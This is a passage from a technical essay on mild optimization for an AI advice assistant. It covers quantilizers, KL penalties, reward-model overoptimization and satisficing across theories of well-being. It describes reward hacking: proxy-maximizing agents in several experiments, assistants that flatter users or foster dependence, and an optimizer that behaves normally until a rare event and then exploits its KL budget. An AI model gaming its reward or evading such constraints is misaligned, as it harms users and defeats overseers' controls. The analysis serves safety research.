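The man's ratings could easily have errors of this kind. Suppose 1% of B is blunt advice to see a doctor about the tiredness that he blames on work. He rates it badly, but on desire theory it is 100 units better than his rating. Another 1% is advice to quit his job and live on what the novel will earn. He loves hearing this and rates it highly, but it is 100 units worse than his rating. His other ratings are accurate, so the average error is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 discards the first advice and gives the second 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 2 units. If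 the two errors were a million units instead of 100, the average error would still be zero, but the expected loss would be 20,000.

The premise therefore has to limit the average shortfall by itself, without subtracting the gains from options that turn out better than their ratings. The average shortfall in the first version of the example is 1, so the theorem correctly limits the loss at q = 0.5 to 2. Gains of any size then leave the guarantee intact. But a designer who only checks that the ratings are right on average has no guarantee. MIRI lists the related weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The quantilizer can then keep most of the harm in B while losing the benefits that had offset it.

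### Three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. For each, he supplied recordings of people playing and a proxy that differed from true performance. He trained the quantilizers to copy only the recordings with the highest proxy scores, and compared them with systems that copied all the recordings and systems trained to maximize the proxy.

- *Mountain Car*: a car starts between two hills and should reach the finish as fast as possible. The proxy is how far to the right the car is. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. There were 901 recordings.
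- *Hopper*: a simulated robot should move forward without falling. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. There were 3,835 recordings, made by Carey and a student volunteer.
- *Video Pinball*: the player should score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The proxy is the score in the game. The maximizer trapped the ball. There were 380 recordings.

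The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, and those with larger q did about the same as imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract states that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but it outperformed imitation only on Hopper.

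Carey had expected the best results on Video Pinball, the only task where the proxy could never understate performance and so the only one to which the quantilizer's guarantee applied. The quantilizer probably succeeded on Hopper because people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, which made the highest-scoring recordings good ones to copy. The guarantee limits losses but does not ensure any improvement over B. In practice, a quantilizer also has fewer examples to learn from. At q = 0.1, the pinball quantilizer had about 38 games to copy, while the imitator had 380.

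These tests are small, and none involves advice or well-being, but they suggest that quantilizing is worthwhile only if U is a good guide among ordinary options. If it isn't, an assistant that simply gave the man typical advice could serve him better.

### How far to narrow the selection

Suppose the dependent life from the previous section still makes up one option in 1,000 and has the highest U, but its D is now far worse, at −50. Across the other 999 options, U and D are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6.

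| q | Chance of the dependent life | Its effect on expected D | Effect of the other options | Expected D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | −0.25 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −5.00 | 1.46 | −3.54 |

Each time q is halved, the chance of choosing the dependent life doubles. The rest of the selection also improves, but by a smaller amount each time. As q falls, expected D therefore rises to a peak at about q = 0.16, then declines and turns negative a little below q = 0.04. A maximizer would choose the dependent life every time and get a D of −50.

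In this example a moderate quantilizer does better on average than both imitation and maximization, as its supporters hope, but the average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. At q = 0.1, 99 people in 100 get better advice than usual, and one gets the dependent life. If a million people used such an assistant, about 10,000 would get the dependent life, compared with 1,000 under ordinary advice.

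### Twenty evenings of mild optimization

So far, each option has been a whole course of advice. An assistant that quantilizes each evening's answer separately would be simpler to build, but the guarantee would be much weaker.

Suppose that on any evening half of ordinary advice is simple reassurance, and the man always rates reassurance above the rest. One evening of reassurance is harmless, but twenty in a row would leave him unable to make a decision without the assistant. If the advice in B is independent from one evening to the next, the probability of twenty reassuring evenings in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An assistant that quantilizes each evening at q = 0.5 is at most twice as likely as a friend to say any particular thing that evening. But it is certain to reassure him on all twenty evenings, which makes the sequence about a million times more likely than under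 B.

If harm adds up from one evening to the next, this problem doesn't arise, because each evening's expected harm is at most twice the ordinary level, and so is the total. The danger arises when harm depends on the pattern across evenings. Dependence, isolation and gradual changes in what someone wants, where theories of well-being are most likely to disagree, all plausibly work this way.

The alternative is to quantilize once over whole policies, where a policy is a complete plan for what to advise in any circumstances. At q = 0.5, twenty evenings of reassurance would then have a probability of at most two in a million. The assistant could still choose its advice one evening at a time, based on what it had already said, as long as the whole sequence had the same probabilities as under a single quantilizer.

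This protection reduces the gain in ratings. Suppose that ratings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 each evening. Quantilizing every evening at q = 0.5 raises the twenty-evening total by about 16. Quantilizing once over the whole policy at q = 0.5 raises it by only about 3.6, because good and bad evenings partly cancel out within each policy. But quantilizing the whole policy is more efficient. At a q of about 0.0005, it could also raise the total by 16 while making no sequence more than about 2,000 times likelier, whereas quantilizing every evening can make a sequence a million times likelier.

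A whole-policy quantilizer is harder to build because its designer needs a base distribution over six months of advice and a way to predict how the man will rate that advice. Recordings of single conversations contain little evidence about either.

### Who or what sets q

Some AI safety researchers object that there is no principled way to choose q, because nobody knows how true value changes as q falls from 1, which is imitation, toward zero, which approaches maximization. In one possible world, the best q is about 0.45 and anything below 0.3 is disastrous. In another, values above 0.2 are of little use, and q can safely go as low as 0.05. No single q suits both worlds, and designers can't tell which world they are in without already knowing what true value is.

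The example of the dependent life has the same problem. The best q is about 0.03 if that life has a D of −5, about 0.16 if D is −50, and about 0.75 if D is −500. A designer who examined 500 ordinary courses of advice would have a 61% chance of finding no case of the dependent life, and without one could not tell these situations apart.

One reply is that a designer can set q using a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases like those in its training data. Researchers can estimate this limit by testing the model on cases held back from training. A designer who knows U's average error under B can calculate how large the error could be at each q, and then choose the q with the best guaranteed result.

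For well-being, this means finding the q that maximizes expected U minus the average shortfall divided by q. The results below assume that U is normally distributed across B.

| Average shortfall under B | Best q | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.94 |

A more accurate proxy therefore justifies harder selection. The guarantee holds on every theory if the figure in the first column is the largest of the three shortfalls, averaged over B.

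If the designer knows only a limit on the average error, the best rule is always a quantilizer. If the designer also knows where the proxy is most uncertain, the best rule sometimes also discards the very top of the ranking. In the example above, discarding the top thousandth would remove the dependent life entirely.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) instead derives a cutoff from the fraction of states that show a false reward. Its agent visits every state of a simple environment, then settles at random in one whose observed reward is above the cutoff. With rewards between 0 and 1, the cutoff that gives the best guarantee is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states with false rewards. If 1% of the states have false rewards, the cutoff is 0.9, and if 4% do, it is 0.8. The designer has to know roughly how many states have false rewards, but not which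 ones.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets the cap from data. The designer supplies a policy known to be safe, a measurable loss, an upper limit on that loss and an acceptable level of risk. The method caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, and uses calibration data to estimate the risk at different caps. The cap corresponds to 1/q. The designer still has to decide how much risk to accept, but this is easier to think about than a value of q.

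These methods answer the objection only where someone can measure the loss. For the man's assistant, that means scoring a sample of ordinary advice on each of the three theories. The designer would need a version of each theory definite enough to produce a score, but would not have to decide which theory is true. Fletcher's unweighted list, for example, can't be used to calculate a shortfall until someone adds weights. Rare disasters are also a problem, because a test on a few hundred cases can put an upper bound on the average shortfall only if the designer already has a bound on how bad a single case can be. The theories may disagree about that bound too.

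## Conservative policy updates: penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers of language models often let training change a model's behaviour but penalize it for moving away from an earlier version, the reference model. They seldom set a hard cap like the quantilizer's. If the man's assistant optimizes mildly at all, it probably does so through a penalty.

### The penalty and its solution

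Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a reference model trained to imitate text and demonstrations. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy U. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score high on U minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

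The reference model takes the place of the base distribution. Let B(a) be the probability it gives to response a, and P(a) the probability after training. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/B(a)).

It is zero when the two models behave identically. Training tries to maximize

expected U − β × KL,

where β is the price, in points of U, of one nat of KL.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* is one of several papers that derive the best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(a) to zero gives

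U(a) − β × (log(P(a)/B(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since λ is the same for every response, rearranging gives

P(a) = B(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's old probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose the man asks whether his novel is ready to send to agents, and the reference model gives three kinds of answer.

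| Answer | U | Reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0 | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| Bland | 1 | 68% | 72% | 38% |
| Flattering | 3 | 2% | 16% | 60% |

The KL divergence is 0.26 nats at β = 1 and 1.77 nats at β = 0.5. Halving β squares every multiplier, so the multiplier for flattery rises from about 20 to about 400. No answer's probability falls to zero, but blunt advice becomes rare.

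### How much improvement a nat buys

Suppose U is normally distributed across B, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(U/β) moves it to the right by 1/β and leaves its width unchanged. The average gain is then 1/β and the KL is 1/(2β²), so

gain = √(2 × KL).

When scores are normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model can raise the average score by at most 2 standard deviations, and one with 8 nats can raise it by at most 4. Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of this limit.

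If D and U are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, well-being as measured by desire theory rises by 1.2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 2.4 at 8 nats. As in the earlier ellipse example, a tighter penalty only reduces the benefit.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gain that doesn't require a normal distribution. The gain is β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the trained model to the reference model and one in the opposite direction. In the normal case, each divergence is 1/(2β²), so the gain is 1/β, as above.

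We can place other mild optimizers on the same scale. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest U, without any further training. If no two responses tie, the winner's position in the ranking, u, runs from 0 to 1 with density n × u^(n−1), where a single random draw would have a density of 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

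This becomes an upper bound when there are ties, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains. The calculation is easier for a quantilizer because every surviving option is exactly 1/q times as likely as before, which makes the KL divergence log(1/q).

| Method | KL in nats | Gain in U | Highest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
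| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.37 | 3.72 |

Best-of-n comes closer to the limit, so it looks better if KL is the right measure of caution. But best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, because the response has to appear among the n draws. Best of 10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same cap of 10, and the quantilizer achieves higher U under that cap. Which method is more cautious depends on whether the designer is worried about the average movement away from the reference model or the largest increase in any one response's probability.

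### Rare responses are cheap to promote

KL is an average over what the trained model does, so a response that the model gives 10% of the time contributes only 10% of its log ratio. Consider a kind of response that the reference model gives one time in a million. Raising it to 10%, and scaling everything else down evenly, costs

0.1 × log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × log(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats.

This KL is lower than the KL from choosing the best of ten responses. A quantilizer with this KL has a q of about 0.35 and can raise the response's probability to at most about 3 in a million.

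The twenty reassuring evenings from the previous section had a probability of about one in a million under ordinary advice. An assistant could give that sequence to one user in ten, and its KL divergence from ordinary advice would be about 1.06 nats over all twenty evenings. A developer who looked only at the KL would judge this assistant more cautious than best-of-10.

A policy that maximizes U minus the penalty would raise the rare response's probability to 10% only if the proxy scored that response highly enough. If all other responses had equal scores, its U would have to be about 11.6 × β higher than theirs. The penalty therefore protects against rare harm to the extent that the proxy never gives rare responses enormous scores.

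The dependent life shows what happens at more ordinary ratings. Suppose again that it makes up one in 1,000 courses of advice, with U = 4 and D = −3, and that U and D are otherwise jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6.

| β | KL | Chance of the dependent life | Most a quantilizer with that KL allows | Expected D with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 0.11% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 3.2% | 0.18% | 0.48 |
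| 0.5 | 2.81 | 29% | 1.7% | −0.01 |

Expected D peaks at about 0.51 when β is about 0.8. A well-chosen penalty helps here, but at every level of KL divergence, many more people end up in the dependent life than with a quantilizer.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as true value plus error. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. When true value is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, the true value of these policies is no better than the reference model's.

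The construction slightly raises the total probability of all responses that score above some threshold t. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score and gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the reference model. Errors above a million are rarer still, but raising their probability to one in 50,000 adds at least 20 points and gives a KL divergence of only about 0.0006 nats. The second policy has a higher average score and a lower KL divergence, and 49,999 of every 50,000 responses are what the reference model would have given anyway.

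The result is much better if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. They also point out that the bad policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them.

To see which case real reward models resemble, they examined two open ones. Scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores and found some that the language model was extremely unlikely to write. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence from the reference model and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is fairly reassuring about those two models, but the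 search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Neither model scored six months of advice, during which one very dependent user might give hundreds of top ratings.

### When the reference model is an imitation

The designer of an assistant would like to keep it close to what a trusted adviser would do, but has only a model that learned to predict such an adviser. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the assistant close to the model does not ensure that it stays close to what the adviser would do.

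Suppose a good counsellor would never tell the man to stop seeing his brother. Finite data can't rule this advice out, so an imitator trained on it gives the advice a probability of, say, one in 1,000. An assistant that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the counsellor, because it sometimes does something the counsellor never does. Training an imitator makes the KL from the counsellor to the imitator small, which penalizes the imitator for missing things the counsellor does but does much less to stop it from adding things the counsellor wouldn't do.

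The main theorem concerns new situations. Cohen and colleagues model the imitator as an ideal Bayesian predictor that gives higher prior probability to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. This predictor can't rule out that the adviser behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then maximizes the reward, because all the past data fit this hypothesis as well as they fit normal behaviour. If the event and the reward have a short description, the predictor gives the hypothesis a noticeable probability. An optimizer can then wait for the event and follow the reward-maximizing policy, with a KL penalty limited by the length of that description.

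More data helps little because, although the predictor learns about any event that has already happened, simple new events keep occurring. The safe budget therefore grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The lifetime penalty is also the sum of the expected penalties at each step, so an assistant that behaved exactly like the reference model for five months would have its whole budget left for the sixth.

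Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for moving away from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They report that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

Changing the measure of distance would not help much. A limit of 0.1 on total variation distance, for example, would let a policy devote a tenth of its behaviour to anything at all, even if the reference model were a perfect copy of the trusted adviser. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the adviser would do. They call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They have formal guarantees for it but no practical way to build it yet. The man's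 assistant would apply the same principle by referring him to a person when his situation is unlike any in the recorded advice.

### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on over-optimization. The researchers could not afford enough human judgements to measure true reward at every stage of training, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called it the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies.

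As optimization went on, the gold reward first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, and constants a and b that depend on the proxy, the gold reward followed two formulas:

- for best-of-n, gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, gold reward = d × (a − b × log d).

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula for best-of-n on data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. The formula implies that the gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the KL at which it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is about seven.

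Larger proxies and more data made the decline gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. At any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also advise against using KL to compare different methods, since a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

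The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails. Light-tailed error that is independent of true value would not produce the decline, so they think the decline probably comes from dependence between the two. Serious harm according to a rival theory of well-being required the same kind of dependence.

The same pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

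Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the amount of preference data enters. In their model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. For gold rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the gain is at most

√(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM)).

Once the KL budget exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, increasing it further can't raise this ceiling. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward.

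Under this law, collecting more ratings is a slow way to fix a proxy. If the gain grows with the square root of log M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes about a trillion comparisons. Suppose p is 1 and the assistant learned the man's preferences from one comparison on each of 180 evenings. The ceiling is then about 3.4 standard deviations, and increasing the KL budget beyond about 5.9 nats does not raise it.

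Recent measurements show that the reward gained at a given KL divergence from the reference model depends on the optimization method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarization and on safe responses to harmful prompts. Best-of-n stayed close to the theoretical limit on reward at every KL, up to n = 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well short, so much of their movement away from the reference model did not increase reward. An assistant trained with either algorithm could therefore move further from ordinary advice for the same rise in ratings.

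Best-of-n has trouble when the proxy is poor because it always picks the response with the top score. A softer version draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-rated responses more likely to be chosen. Aminian and colleagues found that this reduces over-optimization, especially with low-quality proxies. This method resembles a quantilizer.

### Averaging reward models and distrusting uncertain scores

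A developer can also improve the proxy by training several reward models on the same kind of data and averaging them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if scores are bounded, the true reward then approaches what a perfect proxy would achieve, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of models. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero for every response. Errors caused by people's fondness for flattery don't average out, because every model trained on their ratings would learn to favor it.

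Pessimistic methods go further and lower a response's score when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general rule, which replaces the scores r for one response with

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β)).

Suppose eight of ten models give a reply a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. The average is 2.2 and the worst score is −1. At β = 1, the rule gives 0.54. This result approaches the average as β grows and the worst score as β shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule subtracts their variance divided by 2β from the average. The pessimism is a deliberate choice. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper reverses the signs and gives the reply 2.78, so uncertainty raises its score above the average.

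Hahami and colleagues don't suggest it, but a designer could replace the reward models with H, D and O, so that the rule lowers the score of anything the theories disagree about. This would require a common scale for the three theories, and β would determine how much weight the least favourable theory gets.

A developer can also use disagreement between reward models to decide where to apply the KL penalty. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, penalizes only the images that the proxy ranks far higher than two other reward models do. It reports that penalizing about 10% of images is enough to prevent the proxy from rising while quality falls. This would help with advice only if the other reward models ranked the harmful responses far lower than the proxy does. If all the reward models were trained on end-of-conversation ratings, they would rank the flattery similarly,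 and it would escape the penalty.

### Distance without direction

None of these researchers apply their results to theories of well-being, but one inference favours the proposal. The inequality behind the limit of √(2 × KL) works in both directions, so it also limits how far a policy's expected score can fall on any theory whose scores are normally distributed under the reference model. At 0.02 nats, the expected score on each such theory can drop by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the designer doesn't have to know which theory is true. At 2 nats, the limit is 2 standard deviations.

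The limit is the same for gains and losses. If O has a correlation of −0.6 with the man's ratings on some topic, such as the quality of his novel, then 2 nats of training lower O by 1.2 standard deviations while raising U by 2. The KL penalty is the same as for a topic where the correlation is +0.6. If rare disasters give a theory's scores a heavy lower tail, the limit fails for the same reason as in the theorem about heavy-tailed proxies.

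Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result about training with automated checks, such as tests for computer code. The check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. No method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers, because the record would be the same if the correct answers and the hacks were swapped. An update that removes hacks in one case would remove correct answers in the other. A KL penalty uses only the model and the check, so it can't give this guarantee either.

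The man's ratings leave the same ambiguity. If he gives top marks to both flattery and honest encouragement, a hedonist may count both as successes, while a desire theorist counts the flattery as a hack. The ratings and the reference model are the same whichever theorist is right, so no penalty computed from these two alone can determine whether the assistant should flatter him less.

Moya and colleagues have an auditor label some of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect, and they use the labels to steer training away from hacks. In their tests, including one with a language model, this reduced hacks and increased correct answers. An auditor of advice would have to rely on a theory of well-being or label only the cases on which the theories agree.

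A designer who can score advice on all three theories can also check in advance whether each score will rise or fall. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the change in any second score, such as D, equals that score's covariance with the multiplier exp(U/β)/Z among the reference model's responses. In their tests, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough to estimate the change in the proxy itself. If the covariances for H, D and O are all positive, the best policy at that β is better than the reference model on all three theories, on average. But a sample of 1,000 has only about one chance in 1,000 of containing a one-in-a-million response, so this check would miss the kind of harm that incurs the smallest penalty.

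*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. As He and colleagues point out, two responses with the same U keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model advises the man to take the better-paid job four times as often as it advises him to protect his writing time, and he rates both answers equally. The trained assistant will still recommend the job four times as often. If the reference model learned from writing that treats income as the measure of success, the assistant would pass that view on to him, and a stronger penalty would preserve more of it. Training could make the two answers equally common only if he rated the advice to protect his writing time about 1.4β higher.

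The reference model may also change. He and colleagues periodically replace theirs with a recent version of the model in training, because a fixed one slows learning. A developer who releases a new assistant every few months and uses the previous one as the reference does the same thing more slowly. If U stays normal and each round moves the assistant 0.5 nats from its current reference, each round raises the mean of U by 1 standard deviation. After ten rounds, the mean has risen by 10 standard deviations and the assistant is 50 nats from the first reference model.

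## Aiming for enough on every theory instead of the most on one

A KL penalty limits how far an assistant's advice moves, but not in which direction. A designer who can score advice on hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory has a more direct option, which is to reject any course that scores too low on any of them. The assistant then looks for a course that is good enough on every theory, without trying to maximize its score on any one.

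### Thresholds and caps

Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) distinguishes two versions. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing as a way to end a search. Someone who sees options one at a time takes the first acceptable one, which saves the effort of looking further. The philosopher Michael Slote made the stronger claim that it can be reasonable to choose a satisfactory outcome while knowing that a better one is available. In his example, a dying man in a fairy tale gets one wish and asks for his family to be comfortably well off, although he could have asked for more.

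A related approach is to cap the score that the assistant maximizes, so that points above the cap don't count. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) illustrates the difference with an AI that makes paperclips and has a target of nine. A satisficer has met its target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer whose utility is capped at nine would keep counting its paperclips, because each recount makes it slightly more certain of having enough. An assistant with a capped score might similarly keep asking the man whether he is really happy.

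### Five courses of advice

Suppose the assistant is choosing among five pieces of advice. The scores are invented, and the man's present life scores zero on each theory.

| Course | H | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: he sleeps better and sees his brother every week | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: he gives up on publication and spends his evenings with cheerful friends | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| C: he depends on the assistant for company | 10 | −4 | −5 |
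| D1: he writes a second, better novel | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| E: he moves to the coast, as he has long wanted | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes H picks C. A threshold of 1 on every theory rules out C and leaves A, B and D1, since E fails it too. Each remaining option is an improvement on every theory, but the theories rank B and D1 differently. B beats D1 by 6 to 1 on hedonism, while D1 scores higher on the other two theories. The thresholds can't decide between them, so the assistant would have to pick at random or ask the man.

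A threshold of 2 leaves only A, which ends the disagreement, but A is 4 points worse than B by the hedonist's standards and 3 points worse than D1 by the desire theorist's. If we treat the units as equal, A totals 6, while B and D1 each total 8.

### Thresholds compared with limits on distance

If the designer sets each threshold just above the man's present life, the assistant accepts exactly the part of the agreement region where H, D and O are all higher. Limits on distance don't guarantee this. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, 3.2% of users got the dependent life at β = 1, while none would have got it with a threshold on D.

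This depends on the scores being right. A threshold doesn't limit how strange the advice can be, so advice nobody has ever given would pass if its predicted scores were high enough. Predictions about such advice are also the most likely to be wrong. If the designer estimated all three scores partly from the man's own reports, skilled flattery could raise all of them at once.

A designer can combine the two kinds of limit by having the assistant draw courses at random from B until one passes. Suppose H, D and O are jointly normal across B, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair.

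| Threshold on every theory | Share of B that passes | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| The average of B | 28% | 3.6 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 4.4% | 22 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 0.24% | 420 |

If a share p of B passes, no course becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was in B. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore applies with p in place of q. With thresholds at the average of B, any harm the scores miss can become at most 3.6 times as common as in ordinary advice.

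### Thresholds act as weights

The choice of thresholds can determine which course is acceptable, so the designer still has to decide how much each theory's goods count, which thresholds were supposed to avoid. Thresholds of 5, 1 and 1 on H, D and O leave only B, and thresholds of 1, 4 and 1 leave only D1. Even C is the only course left if the thresholds are 10, −4 and −5. A designer can make any course the only acceptable one by setting the thresholds equal to its scores, as long as no other course does at least as well on every theory.

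Caps have the same problem. If the assistant maximizes the sum of the three scores, it picks A when each score is capped at 2 and D1 when each is capped at 5.

Equal thresholds aren't neutral either, because which options pass them depends on the units. If the designer measures pleasure in units half as large, every H doubles, and D1 passes a threshold of 2.

The man's present life is an exception, because "better than now" means the same thing in any unit. A designer who accepts any improvement therefore doesn't need to compare the theories' units, but one who wants more must decide how much improvement on one theory to give up for improvement on another.

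### Whether the exact weights matter

Armstrong has argued elsewhere that the exact weights may matter less than they seem to. He imagines an AI that maximizes

w × (preference utility) + (1 − w) × (hedonic utility)

over the whole future. At w = 0.05, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their preferences where this doesn't make them unhappy. At w = 0.95, it carries out any preference that doesn't cause great misery. These futures differ enormously, but Armstrong considers all of them acceptable. He thinks the danger is at the ends of the range. At w = 0, people are happy but their preferences count for nothing. At w = 1, they could be permanently miserable while getting what they choose, as in some forms of depression. His argument concerns cases where the two goals really conflict, since an AI that could maximize both independently would face no such choice.

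A commenter asked why a weight of 5% isn't close enough to zero to be a disaster too. If preference utility is the correct measure, and lowering w from 1 to 0.05 halves it, the loss is as bad as a 50% chance of human extinction. Armstrong replied that people care about both things and have no single true w. He added that they mind losing something they value more than they welcome a gain, so every preference should get some weight. He conceded that his account was vague about how much weight, and that a smooth minimum might work better than a weighted sum.

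The five courses support the commenter's worry. If D gets weight w and H gets 1 − w, the assistant picks C until w reaches 4/9, B from there to 5/9, and D1 above that. A designer who gave desire theory 40% of the weight would still get the dependent life. This happens partly because no other course on the list comes close to C on pleasure. A course with H = 9 and D = 3 would beat C at any w above 1/8.

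More options don't always solve the problem. In Neth's example, pleasure x and friendship y have to satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing (1 − w)x + wy makes 2^y equal to 20w, so a weight of 5% on friendship leaves the man with no friendship. A weight of 20% gives him x = 4 and y = 2, the same total as his starting point of x = 3 and y = 3. Weights between 20% and 80% therefore leave him better off on a theory that counts both equally. Armstrong is right in this case that a wide range of weights is acceptable, but the range is narrower than 5% to 95%, and its limits depend on the available trade-offs.

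### Soft maximin

Maximin judges each course by its lowest score, so it picks A. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) defines smooth versions of this and similar rules for agents with several objectives. Soft maximin averages the scores, weighting each score s in proportion to exp(−αs), so low scores count for more, especially when α is large.

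| Course | Lowest score | Soft maximin, α = 1 | Soft maximin, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 1.02 | 2.16 |
| C | −5 | −4.73 | −3.00 |
| D1 | 1 | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| E | 0 | 0.27 | 1.79 |

The assistant picks A at α = 1 and D1 at α = 0.1, so its choice now depends on α, as it did on the weights before. C comes last in both cases, which suits a designer who is mainly worried about dependence.

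This formula also has the defect that raising one score can lower the result. If D1's score on desire theory rises from 5 to 10, its soft maximin at α = 1 falls from 1.32 to 1.27, because the higher score gets less weight in the average. Under the rule that Hahami and colleagues derived for disagreeing reward models, raising any one score always raises the result.

### Targets for several quantities at once

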